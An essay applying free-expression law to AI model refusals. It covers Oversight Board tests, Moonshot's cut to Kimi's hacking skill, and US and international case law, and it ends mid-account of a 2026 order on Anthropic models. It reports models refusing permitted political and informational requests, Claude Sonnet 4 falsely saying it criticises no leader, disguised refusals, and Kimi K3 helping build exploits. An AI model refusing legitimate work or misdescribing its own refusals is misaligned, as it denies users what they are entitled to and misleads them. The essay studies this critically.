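# Prior restraint, Article 19 and viewpoint neutrality as standards for AI model refusals

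## Model refusals and the free-expression rules they are compared with

A language model refuses when it declines to produce what a user asked for. In March 2026, in tests for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, repeatedly asked Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 to write a protest flyer criticising a political leader, changing only the leader's name. The model wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III, but none of the five against Xi Jinping. One reply began, "I can't create a flyer critiquing Xi Jinping or any other political leader," which was untrue, since the model wrote the flyers criticising Trump. The Board sent the requests from an Australian internet address to servers mostly in the United States, far from the jurisdiction of Chinese courts.

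If a government had drawn that line, lawyers would test it against the American law on prior restraint, Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and the American ban on viewpoint discrimination. Anthropic is a private company, so none of these rules binds it directly. They are still worth trying on refusals because they are the most developed body of thought on when someone may stop other people from saying or reading things.

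### Where the withholding happens

A developer can make a model withhold something at several points, and the user can see very few of them.

The earliest point at which a developer can restrict a model's answers is the training data. A model learns from an enormous collection of text, and the developer can remove a subject from it beforehand. The next is training on preferred answers, for which *Silenced by Design* (El Touny, 2026) describes the two usual methods. First, the developer shows the model sample requests with ideal replies, some of which are refusals. Then people or other models compare pairs of replies, and the training pushes the model toward the kind they rank higher. If the raters consistently prefer polite refusals, the model learns to refuse politely, including in response to requests that no rater saw. The resulting rule may not be written down anywhere.

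A company's usage policy, which anyone can read, sets out what customers may not do with the model, but it doesn't block anything by itself. The system prompt, a block of instructions placed before the user's message in every conversation, can include an instruction to avoid a topic. A firm that builds its own product on the model can add further instructions. Users don't normally see these instructions.

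Finally, developers use filters called classifiers, which are separate programs that read the request or the answer and block it if it falls in a listed category. The user may then get an error or a stock notice, which is recognisable as a block. A developer can also use the classifier to reroute the request to a weaker model, which answers as well as it can. Unless the product displays a notice of the switch, the user sees only a mediocre answer.

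The Board's setup helps narrow down why the Xi flyers were missing. The Board wrote the system prompt itself, telling the model to follow the user's instructions exactly, and switched off the optional content filters of the two cloud services it used. Training is therefore the most likely source, though the Board says it cannot determine the cause. A training effect would not require anyone at Anthropic to have made a decision about Xi, since a model could learn caution from text in which people who criticise certain rulers come to harm. Someone using an ordinary chatbot can't rule out causes in this way. They can ask the model why it refused, but the Board warns that the reasons models give for refusing are not reliable.

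Some refusals are also hard to recognise. When the Board asked for a satirical poem about a leader, some models returned a poem with no criticism in it. The Board reasonably counted these as refusals, but a user reading quickly might think the model was just bad at satire.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in October 2026, goes a step further, because the withholding never becomes a refusal. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* presents it as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more late-stage training. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot noticed that the model's skill at breaking into software rose steadily during training, although nobody had set out to teach it that. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in the reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises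 tasks and is rewarded for success. The company removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

It then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. Each had up to three attempts per task to turn recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel into working attacks. The uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released one 81.0%. The old K3 had solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), so the new model is far better at hacking than K3 even after the cuts.

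A user who runs into the gap gets no message about it, because the model tries to help and produces an exploit that doesn't work. El Touny reproduces a taxonomy of refusals that separates what a model "should not" do, for safety or policy reasons, from what it "cannot" do, which includes tasks it fails because of gaps in its training data. Moonshot's method turns a decision that the model should not help into an inability to help. The public knows about this only because Moonshot chose to announce it.

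Moonshot had a practical reason for working this way. It was about to publish the model's weights, the files that let anyone run and modify it. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) notes that once such files spread, the developer has much less power to monitor use or update safeguards. A classifier on the company's own servers doesn't cover copies run elsewhere. Trained-in refusals hadn't been working well either. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in tests by British and American government institutes, K3 helped with exploit development without any pushback. Moonshot's stated aim was that its open models should not "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". China had proposed export controls on AI malware technology about a week before the release; AsiaOne reports both facts but does not connect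 them.

### Writing, information and opinions

When the protester asks a model to write the flyer, the protester is the speaker. The model drafts the text, but a person prints it, takes it into the street and answers for it. The Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024) notes that American law treats creating speech, as well as distributing it, as speech. So a refusal to draft comes closest to classic censorship, in which someone is stopped before the words reach the public. The likeness is imperfect because the protester can still write the flyer by hand or try another model, and the police will not seize it.

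A user who asks a model for information is in the position of a reader. El Touny asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarise a magazine article about Lavender, an AI system in Israel's war in Gaza, and a think-tank report on AI in the same war. Copilot declined, citing "blocked content", and declined again when El Touny repeated the request before submitting the paper. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok summarised the material. Both documents were already public, so Copilot's refusal hindered El Touny's attempt to learn what they contained but did not silence their authors. The relevant protection is therefore the right to seek and receive information, which Article 19 explicitly includes.

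The complaint against a refusal is weakest when the user has asked for the model's own opinion. A user who asks whether a president is doing a good job and gets no verdict can still hold any view and publish it. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) counts the freedom not to express an opinion as part of freedom of expression. That freedom belongs to people, not models, but the company behind the model might plausibly claim it. Developers seem to have chosen different approaches to such requests. In the Board's tests, Grok 4 Fast and the two DeepSeek models almost never declined to give a political opinion, while Claude Opus 4 often offered several perspectives instead of the yes or no the Board had asked for. The Board scored such answers as refusals, though someone who had asked for an overview would have called the same text balanced. A policy of giving no opinions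 is hard to fault on free-expression grounds if it covers everyone, but it is open to objection if the model judges one government and declines to judge another.

### What the three rules require

A **prior restraint** stops expression before publication, whereas the law ordinarily lets people speak and penalises them afterwards if they broke it. The rule against prior restraint grew out of opposition to the English licensing system, under which nothing could be printed without the approval of state or church authorities. That system lapsed in 1695, as the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Freedom of Expression in the United States* recounts, and the framers of the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech in the US Constitution, meant to keep it from coming back. The modern forms are a licence that someone must obtain before speaking and a court order not to publish.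 American courts start from a heavy presumption that either is invalid, which the government has to overcome. It failed to do so in 1971, when it tried to stop newspapers from printing a classified study of the Vietnam War. Where officials do screen material in advance, the Congressional Research Service explains, courts may insist on safeguards, such as requiring the government to go promptly to court and prove its case. The rule binds government at every level but ordinarily not private companies.

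**Article 19** of the Covenant, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 16 December 1966, gives everyone the right to hold opinions without interference and the right to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds ...", as quoted in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Freedom of information, opinion and expression* (2013). The first right has no exceptions. A state may restrict the second only if the restriction passes a three-part test, which the UN Human Rights Committee, the body that interprets the Covenant, explains. First, the restriction must rest on a law that people can find, that is precise enough for them to adjust their behaviour to it, and that does not leave officials free to decide as they like. Second, it must protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals; no other aim is allowed. Third,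 it must be necessary and proportionate, so the state must choose the least intrusive measure that would work and show a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat. Unlike the rule on prior restraint, the test applies whether the state acts before or after publication. Article 19 binds the states that have joined the Covenant. It affects companies only indirectly, through each state's duty to protect people from private acts that would impair these freedoms, to the extent that the rights can apply between private parties.

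**Viewpoint neutrality.** This rule also comes from the First Amendment and binds only government. The U.S. Supreme Court stated it most recently in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Colorado had forbidden licensed counsellors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, while expressly allowing them to offer acceptance and support. Eight of the nine justices held that the law, as applied to a counsellor who only talks with clients, discriminates by viewpoint. The Court said that a law that singles out a subject is presumptively unconstitutional, and survives only if the government proves that it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. If a law also dictates which opinions people may express on the subject, the standard is stricter, and governments must nearly always abstain from such laws. For a model, a rule against protest flyers about any head of state would restrict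 a subject, while a rule that allowed flyers praising Xi but none attacking him would discriminate by viewpoint. The Board's own pair of flyers does not fit either case exactly, because both are hostile and only the target changes, and the Board did not ask for any in Xi's favour.

### Law, standard or toolbox

A developer could use these rules in three ways. The first is as binding law, which applies to a refusal only when a government is involved, for instance when officials pressure a company. In 2024 the Supreme Court let the National Rifle Association pursue a claim that a state official had tried to punish its advocacy by coercing regulated firms into dropping it as a customer. If no official was involved, a user whose flyer request was refused has no First Amendment claim.

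A company can also adopt the rules voluntarily and accept criticism when it falls short. The 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights offer a basis for this. They give companies a responsibility to respect human rights, though not a treaty duty, and under Principle 23 companies should look for ways to honour those rights when they face conflicting demands. The Oversight Board already judges Meta's decisions on this basis and wants AI companies to adopt it. Adopting all of Article 19 would be uncomfortable, though, because it permits restrictions that protect the reputations of others but not the company's own. A refusal whose real purpose is to spare the developer bad press would therefore fail the test, even if it looked harmless.

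The least demanding way to use the free-expression rules is to borrow particular devices from them. The requirement of a clear law becomes a published list of what the model will decline, and prompt review by a court becomes a quick way to have a block reconsidered. Looking for the least intrusive measure would have helped with Copilot, where El Touny suggests that a warning about graphic material or an age check could have replaced the refusal. The Board asks for a specific notice whenever a law, a company policy or government pressure has shaped an answer. Moonshot's comparison of the model with and without the cuts could also serve as such a device, and Maier proposes that other developers report the same figures, which would show what a restriction achieves. To judge whether the restriction is proportionate, one would also want to know how much it hinders defenders, such as the teams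 checking old software for security holes, whom Moonshot names among those who gain from open models.

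## Deciding whether rules made for states apply to a private developer

An obvious objection to judging a refusal policy by these rules is that OpenAI and Anthropic are companies, and a company that declines to write something has censored nobody. This is a good objection, but people use it to make several different claims. Some mean only that no court would intervene. Others mean that developers have speech rights of their own, that a chatbot has nothing like the power of a police force, or that a test written for parliaments and courts makes no sense when a business applies it. Each claim could be true without the others, so a good answer to one may not answer another.

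### What American courts would do with a complaint

Courts apply the First Amendment to a private body only when they can treat its conduct as the government's own, which lawyers call state action. For a user complaining about a chatbot, the most promising precedent is Marsh v. Alabama (1946), a case about distributing religious literature on a sidewalk in a company-owned town.

*Marsh v. Alabama* (1946) arose in Chickasaw, a suburb of Mobile owned entirely by the Gulf Shipbuilding Corporation. Chickasaw had houses, sewers, shops, a post office and a policeman paid by the company, and apart from its ownership it was like any other American town. A Jehovah's Witness was handing out religious literature near the post office when company staff told her that she needed a permit and would not get one. She refused to leave, the policeman arrested her, and Alabama convicted her of trespass. The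 U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Justice Black wrote that the more owners open their property to the public for their own advantage, the more the rights of the people using it limit the rights of the owner. He also wrote that the public had the same interest in keeping "the channels of communication" free whether a corporation or a municipality owned the town.

That reasoning could easily be extended to a chatbot, which a company opens to everybody for its own profit and which now handles a lot of people's reading and writing, but the U.S. Supreme Court has since rejected such a broad reading of *Marsh*. The Court did read the case about that broadly for a few years. In *Logan Valley* (1968), it treated a shopping centre near Altoona, Pennsylvania, as the equivalent of Chickasaw's business district and protected union pickets there. Black, who had written *Marsh*, dissented because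 the shopping centre had no homes, sewage plant or post office. Four years later the Court ruled against five young people who had handed out leaflets against the Vietnam War in a shopping centre in Portland, Oregon. In *Hudgens v. NLRB* (1976), it acknowledged that the reasoning of the two decisions was incompatible and that the later one had prevailed. It held that striking warehouse workers had no First Amendment right to picket one of their employer's shops in a mall near Atlanta, where the manager had threatened them with arrest.

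*Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), reproduced on FindLaw, ruled out most of the remaining arguments for treating a private body as the state. A private non-profit, chosen by New York City, ran the public-access channels on Manhattan's cable system. State law required it to give out airtime free, first-come, first-served. Two producers made a film about the non-profit's alleged neglect of East Harlem. The non-profit broadcast the film, but after complaints and a further dispute it suspended them from all its services. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the producers had no First Amendment claim. A private body can count as the state if it performs a function that government has traditionally and exclusively performed, but very few functions qualify. Giving other people somewhere to speak doesn't, since private businesses do it too, as when grocery stores put up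 noticeboards and comedy clubs hold open-mic nights. A government licence, contract or monopoly doesn't make a private body count as the state, and neither does heavy regulation. The majority also worried that otherwise anyone who opened their property for speech would have to admit all comers or close it.

A language model is even less likely than a cable channel to meet this test. No government has ever had a monopoly on drafting flyers or explaining the news, and a developer with large public contracts would still be private. *Marsh* also differs from a refusal because Alabama had used its criminal law to enforce the company's ban, and nobody prosecutes a user for asking a model for something it refuses. A First Amendment suit against a developer would fail unless officials were involved in the refusal, which needs a separate inquiry.

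In *Hudgens* the Court noted that statutes or the common law may protect speech against private owners even where the Constitution does not, and it sent the strikers' case back to the labour board to decide under labour law. In *Halleck* it left open whether the non-profit had broken state law or a contract. So a legislature could in principle give users some protection, and a developer that promised even-handedness in its terms of service might owe it to its customers. Some scholars think the constitutional line is in the wrong place. Lakier's essay *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck*, named after the case, complains that the Court favoured property over speech despite its reputation for protecting speech. Four justices dissented in the case, so the complaint is not a fringe view, but it is not the law.

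### Duties on states to deal with private gatekeepers

International law, by contrast, mostly regulates how states respond to private power and places few duties on companies themselves. Paragraph 7 of General Comment 34 describes, in vague terms, the state's duty to protect people from private interference. A dispute over a press pass best illustrates what that duty can involve.

Robert Gauthier published a small Ottawa newspaper, the *National Capital News*. To use the media facilities in Canada's Parliament, or even take notes while watching a debate, he had to belong to the Parliamentary Press Gallery, a private association of journalists. The Gallery gave him temporary passes but never full membership. In *Robert W. Gauthier v. Canada* (1999), a case before the UN Human Rights Committee, Canada argued that the Gallery was a private body, that the Speaker of the House of Commons did not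 interfere in its affairs, and that Gauthier could always watch the proceedings on television. People now offer a similar defence for AI companies.

The UN Human Rights Committee found that Canada had violated Article 19. It accepted that Parliament could use accreditation to limit access, but the criteria had to be specific, fair and reasonable, and applied transparently. Canada had let a private organisation control access without stepping in, and had left Gauthier no court or parliamentary body to appeal to. Later that year Canada told the Committee that it had appointed an independent expert to review the Gallery's criteria, and that visitors could now take notes.

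This case is useful to critics of AI companies, but its facts are narrow. Public money paid for the press facilities, so the private association was controlling access to something the state provided. A chatbot's refusal to write a poem doesn't restrict access to anything the state provides. The parallel would be much closer if a government closed its enquiry desks and used a company's model to answer questions about benefits or about what Parliament did yesterday. The government would then be responsible for the model's refusals.

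The text of Article 13(3) of the American Convention on Human Rights goes further. The treaty binds many Latin American states but neither the United States nor Canada. The article prohibits restricting expression by indirect means, such as the abuse of "government or private controls" over newsprint, broadcasting frequencies and equipment for spreading information. A widely used language model could plausibly count as such equipment. But the duty still falls on governments. In 1985 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights read the clause as requiring states to ensure that private controls do not restrict expression in this way, so the clause would affect a developer only through whatever law a state passed.

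European judges have interpreted the equivalent duty narrowly. In 1998, residents of Washington, a new town in north-east England, tried to collect signatures against a plan to build a college on the only playing field near the town centre. The centre was a shopping mall called the Galleries, which a public corporation had built and later sold to a private company. Security guards made the campaigners take down their stands, and the manager refused permission in a letter saying that the owner's position on political and religious issues was "one of strict neutrality". The campaigners replied with a list of others who had been allowed to use the mall, including the Salvation Army, British Gas and a stop-smoking campaign. The local council later used the mall to consult residents about its own leadership.

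The campaigners lost in *Appleby and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2003), where the European Court of Human Rights held by six votes to one that freedom of expression brings no "freedom of forum". The Court said a state might have to step in if a private owner's ban prevented any effective exercise of the freedom or destroyed the essence of the right, as could happen in a company town like the one in *Marsh*. The ban at the Galleries did neither. The campaigners could still use public footpaths, go from door to door or approach the local press, and 3,200 people had sent letters in support. They argued that the mall was the easiest and most effective place to reach people, but the Court did not think that was enough. Judge Maruste dissented, arguing that public authorities cannot shed all responsibility for a town centre by selling it.

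Under the same test, the state owes nothing to a protester whose flyer a model refuses to write, because there are many other easy ways to make and distribute it. *Bye, Bye, Appleby* (De Naeyer, 2025) describes a separate opinion in which Judge Pavli criticised this test. The case, *Google v. Russia* (July 2025), concerned fines for videos that Google had left up and an account it had suspended. Pavli argued that the shopping-mall rule no longer suits large online platforms, because they are in the information business themselves and it has become much harder to tell whether a user has genuine alternatives. Pavli thought users need some basic protection against arbitrary exclusion, though not that everyone must have access to a platform. The majority did not take this up. As De Naeyer complains, it decided the complaint about the suspended account on the ground that the fines were grossly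 excessive, which left open what users can demand from a platform. The case also concerned a platform that carries users' posts, so a court would still have to decide whether a model that drafts text is similar enough.

All these authorities support a legal duty on governments. A user could cite them when asking a legislature to act or when complaining that a state had failed to, but none of them lets the user sue OpenAI. The United States ratified the Covenant on the understanding that it does not by itself create rights American courts will enforce, so an American user could not rely on the Covenant alone to sue even the government there.

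### A developer's right to choose

A stronger version of the objection is that the law actively protects refusals, because choosing what to publish is itself an exercise of free speech. A long line of American court decisions supports this. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that required newspapers to give political candidates space to answer critical coverage, holding that the state could not override an editor's decisions about what to print. In *Hurley*, it let the organisers of a Boston parade exclude a gay and lesbian group that wanted to march with a message of pride. The Court held that the organisers did not lose the right to reject the few messages they disliked by letting in nearly everyone else.

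In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this reasoning to social media. Florida and Texas had passed laws in 2021 limiting how large platforms could filter and rank users' posts. The Texas law forbade platforms to remove or demote a post because of its viewpoint. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not worked out everything the laws covered, but it made clear that Texas would probably be unable to enforce its rule against the main feeds of Facebook and YouTube. Texas wanted to correct the mix of opinions on the platforms, and a state may not interfere with private speech for that purpose.

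*Moody* is a problem for anyone who wants a statute requiring chatbots to be viewpoint neutral, because Texas tried to impose very nearly the same requirement on Facebook. If a model's answers are protected speech, as TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues they obviously are, a similar law for models would meet the same obstacle. American law and the Covenant may even conflict here. Under General Comment 34, governments should protect people from private interference with their expression, and *Moody* rules out one of the most direct ways of doing so.

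The scope of this protection is not fully settled. The Court said in *Moody* that ordering a business to carry other people's views raises a First Amendment problem "if, though only if" the business is engaged in expression of its own. The Congressional Research Service cites an older case that did not meet this condition, in which the Court allowed a state to make a shopping centre admit high-school students with pamphlets and petitions. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington advocacy group, also reads *Moody* narrowly. According to its *In NetChoice Cases Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class of Online*, the Court tied the protection closely to the platforms' enforcement of their own published guidelines.

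Justice Barrett joined the majority but raised doubts that bear directly on AI. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a blog by American law professors, lists the kinds of choices that she suggested, in a separate opinion, might get less protection. One is a foreign corporation's decision made at the direction of foreign executives, which would matter to Moonshot and DeepSeek. Another is a platform owner's decision to have an AI tool remove whatever the tool classes as hateful. In a passage the blog quotes, Barrett asked whether, in that case, a human being with First Amendment rights has made any expressive choice at all.

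If Anthropic had written a rule against attacking Xi Jinping, the model's refusal to write the flyers about him would be an editorial decision, perhaps a bad one, and a court might well protect it. If the model picked up its caution from the training text without anyone intending it, it is hard to say whose opinion the refusal expresses. No court has decided whether either kind of refusal is protected. A developer that wants constitutional protection therefore has some reason to write down its refusal rules and follow them, which is also what its critics are asking for.

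The better reply to this line of argument doesn't depend on how those cases come out. *Tornillo*, *Hurley* and *Moody* limit what legislators may order, but they don't protect anyone from criticism. A newspaper that threw away every letter from supporters of one party would be within its rights, but its readers could still fairly call it a bad newspaper. A developer that adopts Article 19 as its own standard is exercising its freedom. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2024) take this position in *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, written for the think tank The Future of Free Speech. They concede that AI companies have no legal obligation to follow human rights standards and have free expression of their own, but they still measure six chatbots' policies against Article 19. Their criticism is moral and has no legal force, and they don't claim otherwise.

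### Going elsewhere

A government that bans a pamphlet can fine the author, and in some countries jail them, whereas an author whose request Claude declines has lost about a minute. They can ask another company's model, download an open-weight one and run it themselves, or write the pamphlet unaided. The last option matters most for the comparison with prior restraint. Of all the objections, this one probably makes talk of censorship sound most overblown, and there is decent evidence for it.

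Models do differ in what they refuse. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) put 64 lawful but controversial requests to each of eight models and found those from xAI, Meta and Mistral the most open and Alibaba's by far the most restrictive on sensitive subjects. Refusals had also become less common since their think tank's 2024 study, in which most of the chatbots declined more than 40 percent of the requests. Competition, public criticism or both may have contributed to the change. In the Oversight Board's tests, models refused an average of 34 percent of requests for critical flyers and poems about governments and leaders in countries that restrict speech. That rate is troubling next to the 14 percent for freer countries, but about two in three requests still succeeded.

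One answer is that censorship can be wrong for reasons other than coercion. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society can silence people without using the law, and that this pressure may be worse than many kinds of political oppression because it "leaves fewer means of escape". If part of the harm in suppressing an opinion is that other people never get to test it, that harm doesn't depend on who suppresses it. J. P. Messina's *Private Censorship* examines suppression by employers, media companies and search engines, and treats it as a moral problem that the state often shouldn't try to solve. Mill would probably have agreed about the state's role. He also thought that people are entitled, as part of their own freedom, to avoid someone whose views they dislike and to warn others to do the same. This line of thought therefore gives reasons to criticise a refusal, and some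 reasons to be cautious about legislating against it.

Mill worried about pressure that people cannot escape, but a user with several other chatbots available can easily switch. Applying his argument to a developer therefore depends on whether those alternatives are as good as they look, and there are a few reasons to doubt that they are.

The Oversight Board found that models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI tended to avoid criticising repressive governments. A user who switches from one of these models to another may therefore find much the same tendency, particularly if it comes from training text that the companies have in common. Open-weight models are a partial solution, because someone with the right skills can retrain one to stop refusing, but most users can't. Of the eight models that Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues examined, three had downloadable weights, and two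 of those, from Alibaba and DeepSeek, ranked lowest for free-speech culture.

Users also have to know that they have been refused before they can go elsewhere. Someone shut out of a shopping mall knows it, but a disguised refusal, such as the toothless satirical poem, gives the user no particular reason to try another product. Defenders of developers should therefore want refusals to be plainly labelled, because their own case depends on users knowing when they have been refused.

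A few models are also being built into many other products. A 2024 opinion piece in TIME described asking ChatGPT and Gemini for examples of how Lenny Bruce, a comedian once convicted of obscenity in American courts, had pushed the boundaries of free speech. Both models praised Bruce as groundbreaking but declined to give examples. According to the piece, much of what the chatbots withhold is available through a search engine or on YouTube, but Microsoft and Google were building the same models into search, word processors and email. People could still type and send whatever they liked in Word or Gmail at the time, and the piece raises the question of what would happen if they could not.

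A state might have a legal duty to act if the ordinary tools for writing and sending text all refused the same political criticism and no realistic way around them remained. That would start to resemble the company town, which the European Court kept as an exception in *Appleby*. Nothing in the evidence shows that this has happened. Short of that, concentration strengthens only the moral case, because a developer whose model is used in thousands of products has more reason to be careful about what it refuses than one whose users can easily leave.

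### Whether a company can run a test written for governments

The last objection is that a company lacks the institutions that inform and check a state when it restricts expression. Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar, and others who may care a great deal about free expression raised it about social media companies, which had begun to describe their content rules in the language of human rights. A state that restricts expression for one of the aims Article 19 allows, such as national security or public order, normally has ministries to gather the facts, a parliament to answer to and courts that can overrule it. Nobody elected Moonshot to decide how much hacking capability programmers around the world should be able to download, and it isn't clear whose national security a developer should consider when its users live in many countries.

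This leaves a developer with two bad options. It could decide that those public aims are not its business, but then it would struggle to justify refusing to help with a biological weapon, a result hardly anyone wants. Or it could weigh those aims itself and act as a kind of unelected government. The vocabulary of human rights would then make its choices sound more legitimate than they are, because a company can call any refusal "necessary and proportionate" without a judge reviewing the claim.

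The UN Guiding Principles avoid part of the difficulty by giving companies a more modest role than governing. Principle 19, as the Oversight Board applies it to AI, covers harm that a company is directly linked to through a business relationship. If a customer builds a product on a model that has absorbed a government's restrictions, the developer should address the effects and help the customer understand when and why they appear. The developer has or can get the knowledge of its own product that this requires, and it doesn't have to assess any country's security needs. No court enforces the Principles, however, so the responsibility they describe is moral and social unless a legislature writes it into law.

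Social media also offers some evidence that companies can apply parts of the test competently. The Oversight Board recommended that Meta tell users when it has removed a post because a government asked. Meta adopted the recommendation in 2024 and published evidence that the notices were reaching people. When a national law conflicts with human rights standards, some companies block the material only in that country. They are looking for the less restrictive measure, and they needed no public mandate to do so. A restriction trained into a model is harder to confine to one country, as the Board's tests from an Australian address suggest.

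The objection that Article 19 does not fit a private developer is strong where the test requires a judgement about the public good, such as whether a risk to public order is serious enough to justify silence. It is much weaker where the test requires clear rules, consistent application and a way to complain, since a company needs no mandate from voters to tell people its rules. The Press Gallery in Ottawa was a private club of journalists, but the UN Human Rights Committee still thought its admission criteria should be specific, fair and open to review. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama make a similarly limited case for their benchmark. They acknowledge that Article 19 was not drafted with generative AI in mind, but argue that it is global and fairly robust, and note that experts had already used it to study other digital companies.

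A developer that rejects the human rights test will still weigh security, health and morals when it decides what its model refuses, but by its own standard, which outsiders may not be able to see. The lack of a mandate is therefore a problem for every refusal policy, including those that never mention human rights, though this doesn't prove that Article 19 is the right standard.

### General-purpose models and a bank's chatbot

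Suppose a bank restricts its customer-service chatbot to questions about accounts and cards, and the chatbot declines a customer's request for a flyer against Xi Jinping. Almost nobody would see a free-expression problem here, and a standard that treated the refusal as one would be a bad standard. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues likewise limit their concerns to models that companies sell as general aids to learning, writing and research. Strict controls are often appropriate in a tool for customer service or technical troubleshooting, because people use it for a particular job.

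The old property cases suggest a reason for the distinction. In *Marsh*, an owner's rights shrank as the owner opened the property to the public. In *Appleby*, the British government warned that a right of access to "quasi-public" places would force theatres and museums to admit people for purposes unrelated to plays or exhibitions, and the campaigners replied that a careful definition could leave theatres out. On this view, the test is what the owner has invited people to do. The bank has invited them to ask about their overdraft, whereas OpenAI and Google have invited them to ask about nearly anything, so their refusal on a political subject departs from the offer and needs a reason.

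This limits some of the replies more than others. The arguments from concentration and from the harm of keeping ideas out of circulation apply only weakly to a narrow tool, since nobody depends on a bank's chatbot for political debate. The Guiding Principles still apply to the bank, as to every company, but it can meet them here by limiting its chatbot to banking. *Gauthier* is different because the breadth of the service did not matter there. A tax office's chatbot may be as narrow as the bank's, but if it is the only practical way to find out the tax rules, the state is responsible for the chatbot's refusals even when a private company built the model and wrote the filters.

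The distinction is also harder to apply to the model underlying a product. The same model may power a bank's assistant, a coding tool, a creative-writing app and the developer's own chatbot, and the Oversight Board points out that customers may find a restriction in the underlying model much harder to override than one they added themselves. If the model avoids criticising certain rulers, the bank will never notice, and the maker of the writing app may not notice until a novelist complains that the model keeps making a fictional dictator sympathetic. An auditor should therefore ask whether a refusal came from the product or the underlying model. Free-expression rules have little relevance to a refusal the bank added to keep its chatbot on the subject of banking. But a refusal that came with the model also affects the novelist, so the developer owes an explanation even though the bank's customers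 would never have asked for one.

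## Finding out whether a government set the refusal

An auditor who has traced a refusal to the underlying model still has to find out whether anyone in government wanted it there. If officials made the developer refuse, the user may have a First Amendment claim against those officials, and it matters much less that the developer is a private company.

Governments get involved to very different degrees. A legislature can forbid certain answers, an agency can send an order to one company, an official can hint at consequences, and a senator can complain. A company may also restrict its model because it expects one of these things to happen. The user sees the same refusal in every case, and would also see it if no official had ever considered the subject.

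### Threats, persuasion and proof

The leading American case arose from paperback sales in Rhode Island, which in the 1950s set up a Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth. The commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unfit for people under eighteen, but it could not ban or seize anything. In its notices, it thanked the distributor in advance for cooperating, then said that it had a duty to recommend obscenity prosecutions and that the local police had the list. A police officer usually called soon afterwards to ask what the distributor had done in response. Max Silverstein, who distributed Bantam's books in the state, received at least 35 notices and stopped selling the listed titles.

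Four publishers sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island argued that the commission only gave advice, which Silverstein was free to ignore. The Court replied that people do not lightly disregard a public officer's thinly veiled threat to prosecute them. It treated the notices as a prior restraint and objected that the publishers got no hearing and no judge reviewed the books. The publishers could sue even though the commission had never written to them. This is encouraging for users of AI models, because officials who want a model to refuse something will write to its developer rather than to them.

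In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court held unanimously that an official may criticise a group and urge others to drop it, but may not threaten to use state power to punish or suppress its speech. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, allegedly told executives at Lloyd's of London that she would go easier on their other breaches of insurance law if they stopped insuring gun groups such as the National Rifle Association (NRA). To tell persuasion from threats, courts consider the official's words and tone, whether the official has power over the listener, whether the listener felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences. The case had not gone to trial, and the Court held only that the NRA's allegations, if true, described coercion. *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, a column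 in the technology newsletter Platformer, overstates the ruling by describing it as a finding that New York had acted improperly.

Under *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), proving that officials applied pressure is not enough to bring a case. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users had collected many messages in which federal officials urged platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that they lacked standing, the right to bring the case. They needed to link the removal of a particular person's posts to a particular official's pressure on that platform about that subject. But the platforms had their own reasons for removing such posts, had begun doing so before much of the pressure, and sometimes refused the officials' requests. Because the plaintiffs wanted an order against future pressure, they also had to show that it was likely to affect them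 again. The Court did not decide whether the officials had broken the law.

This would be even harder to prove about a chatbot, because a cautious habit that a model picked up in training may not be traceable to a particular date or rule. When a platform removes a post, the removal has a date, and the platform can usually look up the rule it applied.

Jack Balkin, a constitutional scholar at Yale, argues that modern censors go to the companies that host or carry an author's words, rather than prosecuting the author, because there are few such companies and they can block material automatically. He calls one result digital prior restraint, since the companies can block material before anyone sees it and before a judge has considered it. Another is collateral censorship, in which a company blocks too much because it faces penalties for what it lets through and loses little by blocking something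 harmless. An AI developer has at least as strong an incentive to block too much, since it earns very little from any one answer and could lose a product over it. SpeechMap's *Algorithmic Prior Restraint* extends Balkin's idea from blocking finished writing to declining to help with the writing, which is a more contestable claim.

### The order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government stopped relying on hints. On June 9 Anthropic had released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, came with classifiers that blocked many requests about cybersecurity and almost all requests about biology. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Reuters quotes a person close to the company as saying that the government had tested Fable 5 before the release and approved it (*US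 saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Miami Herald, 2026).

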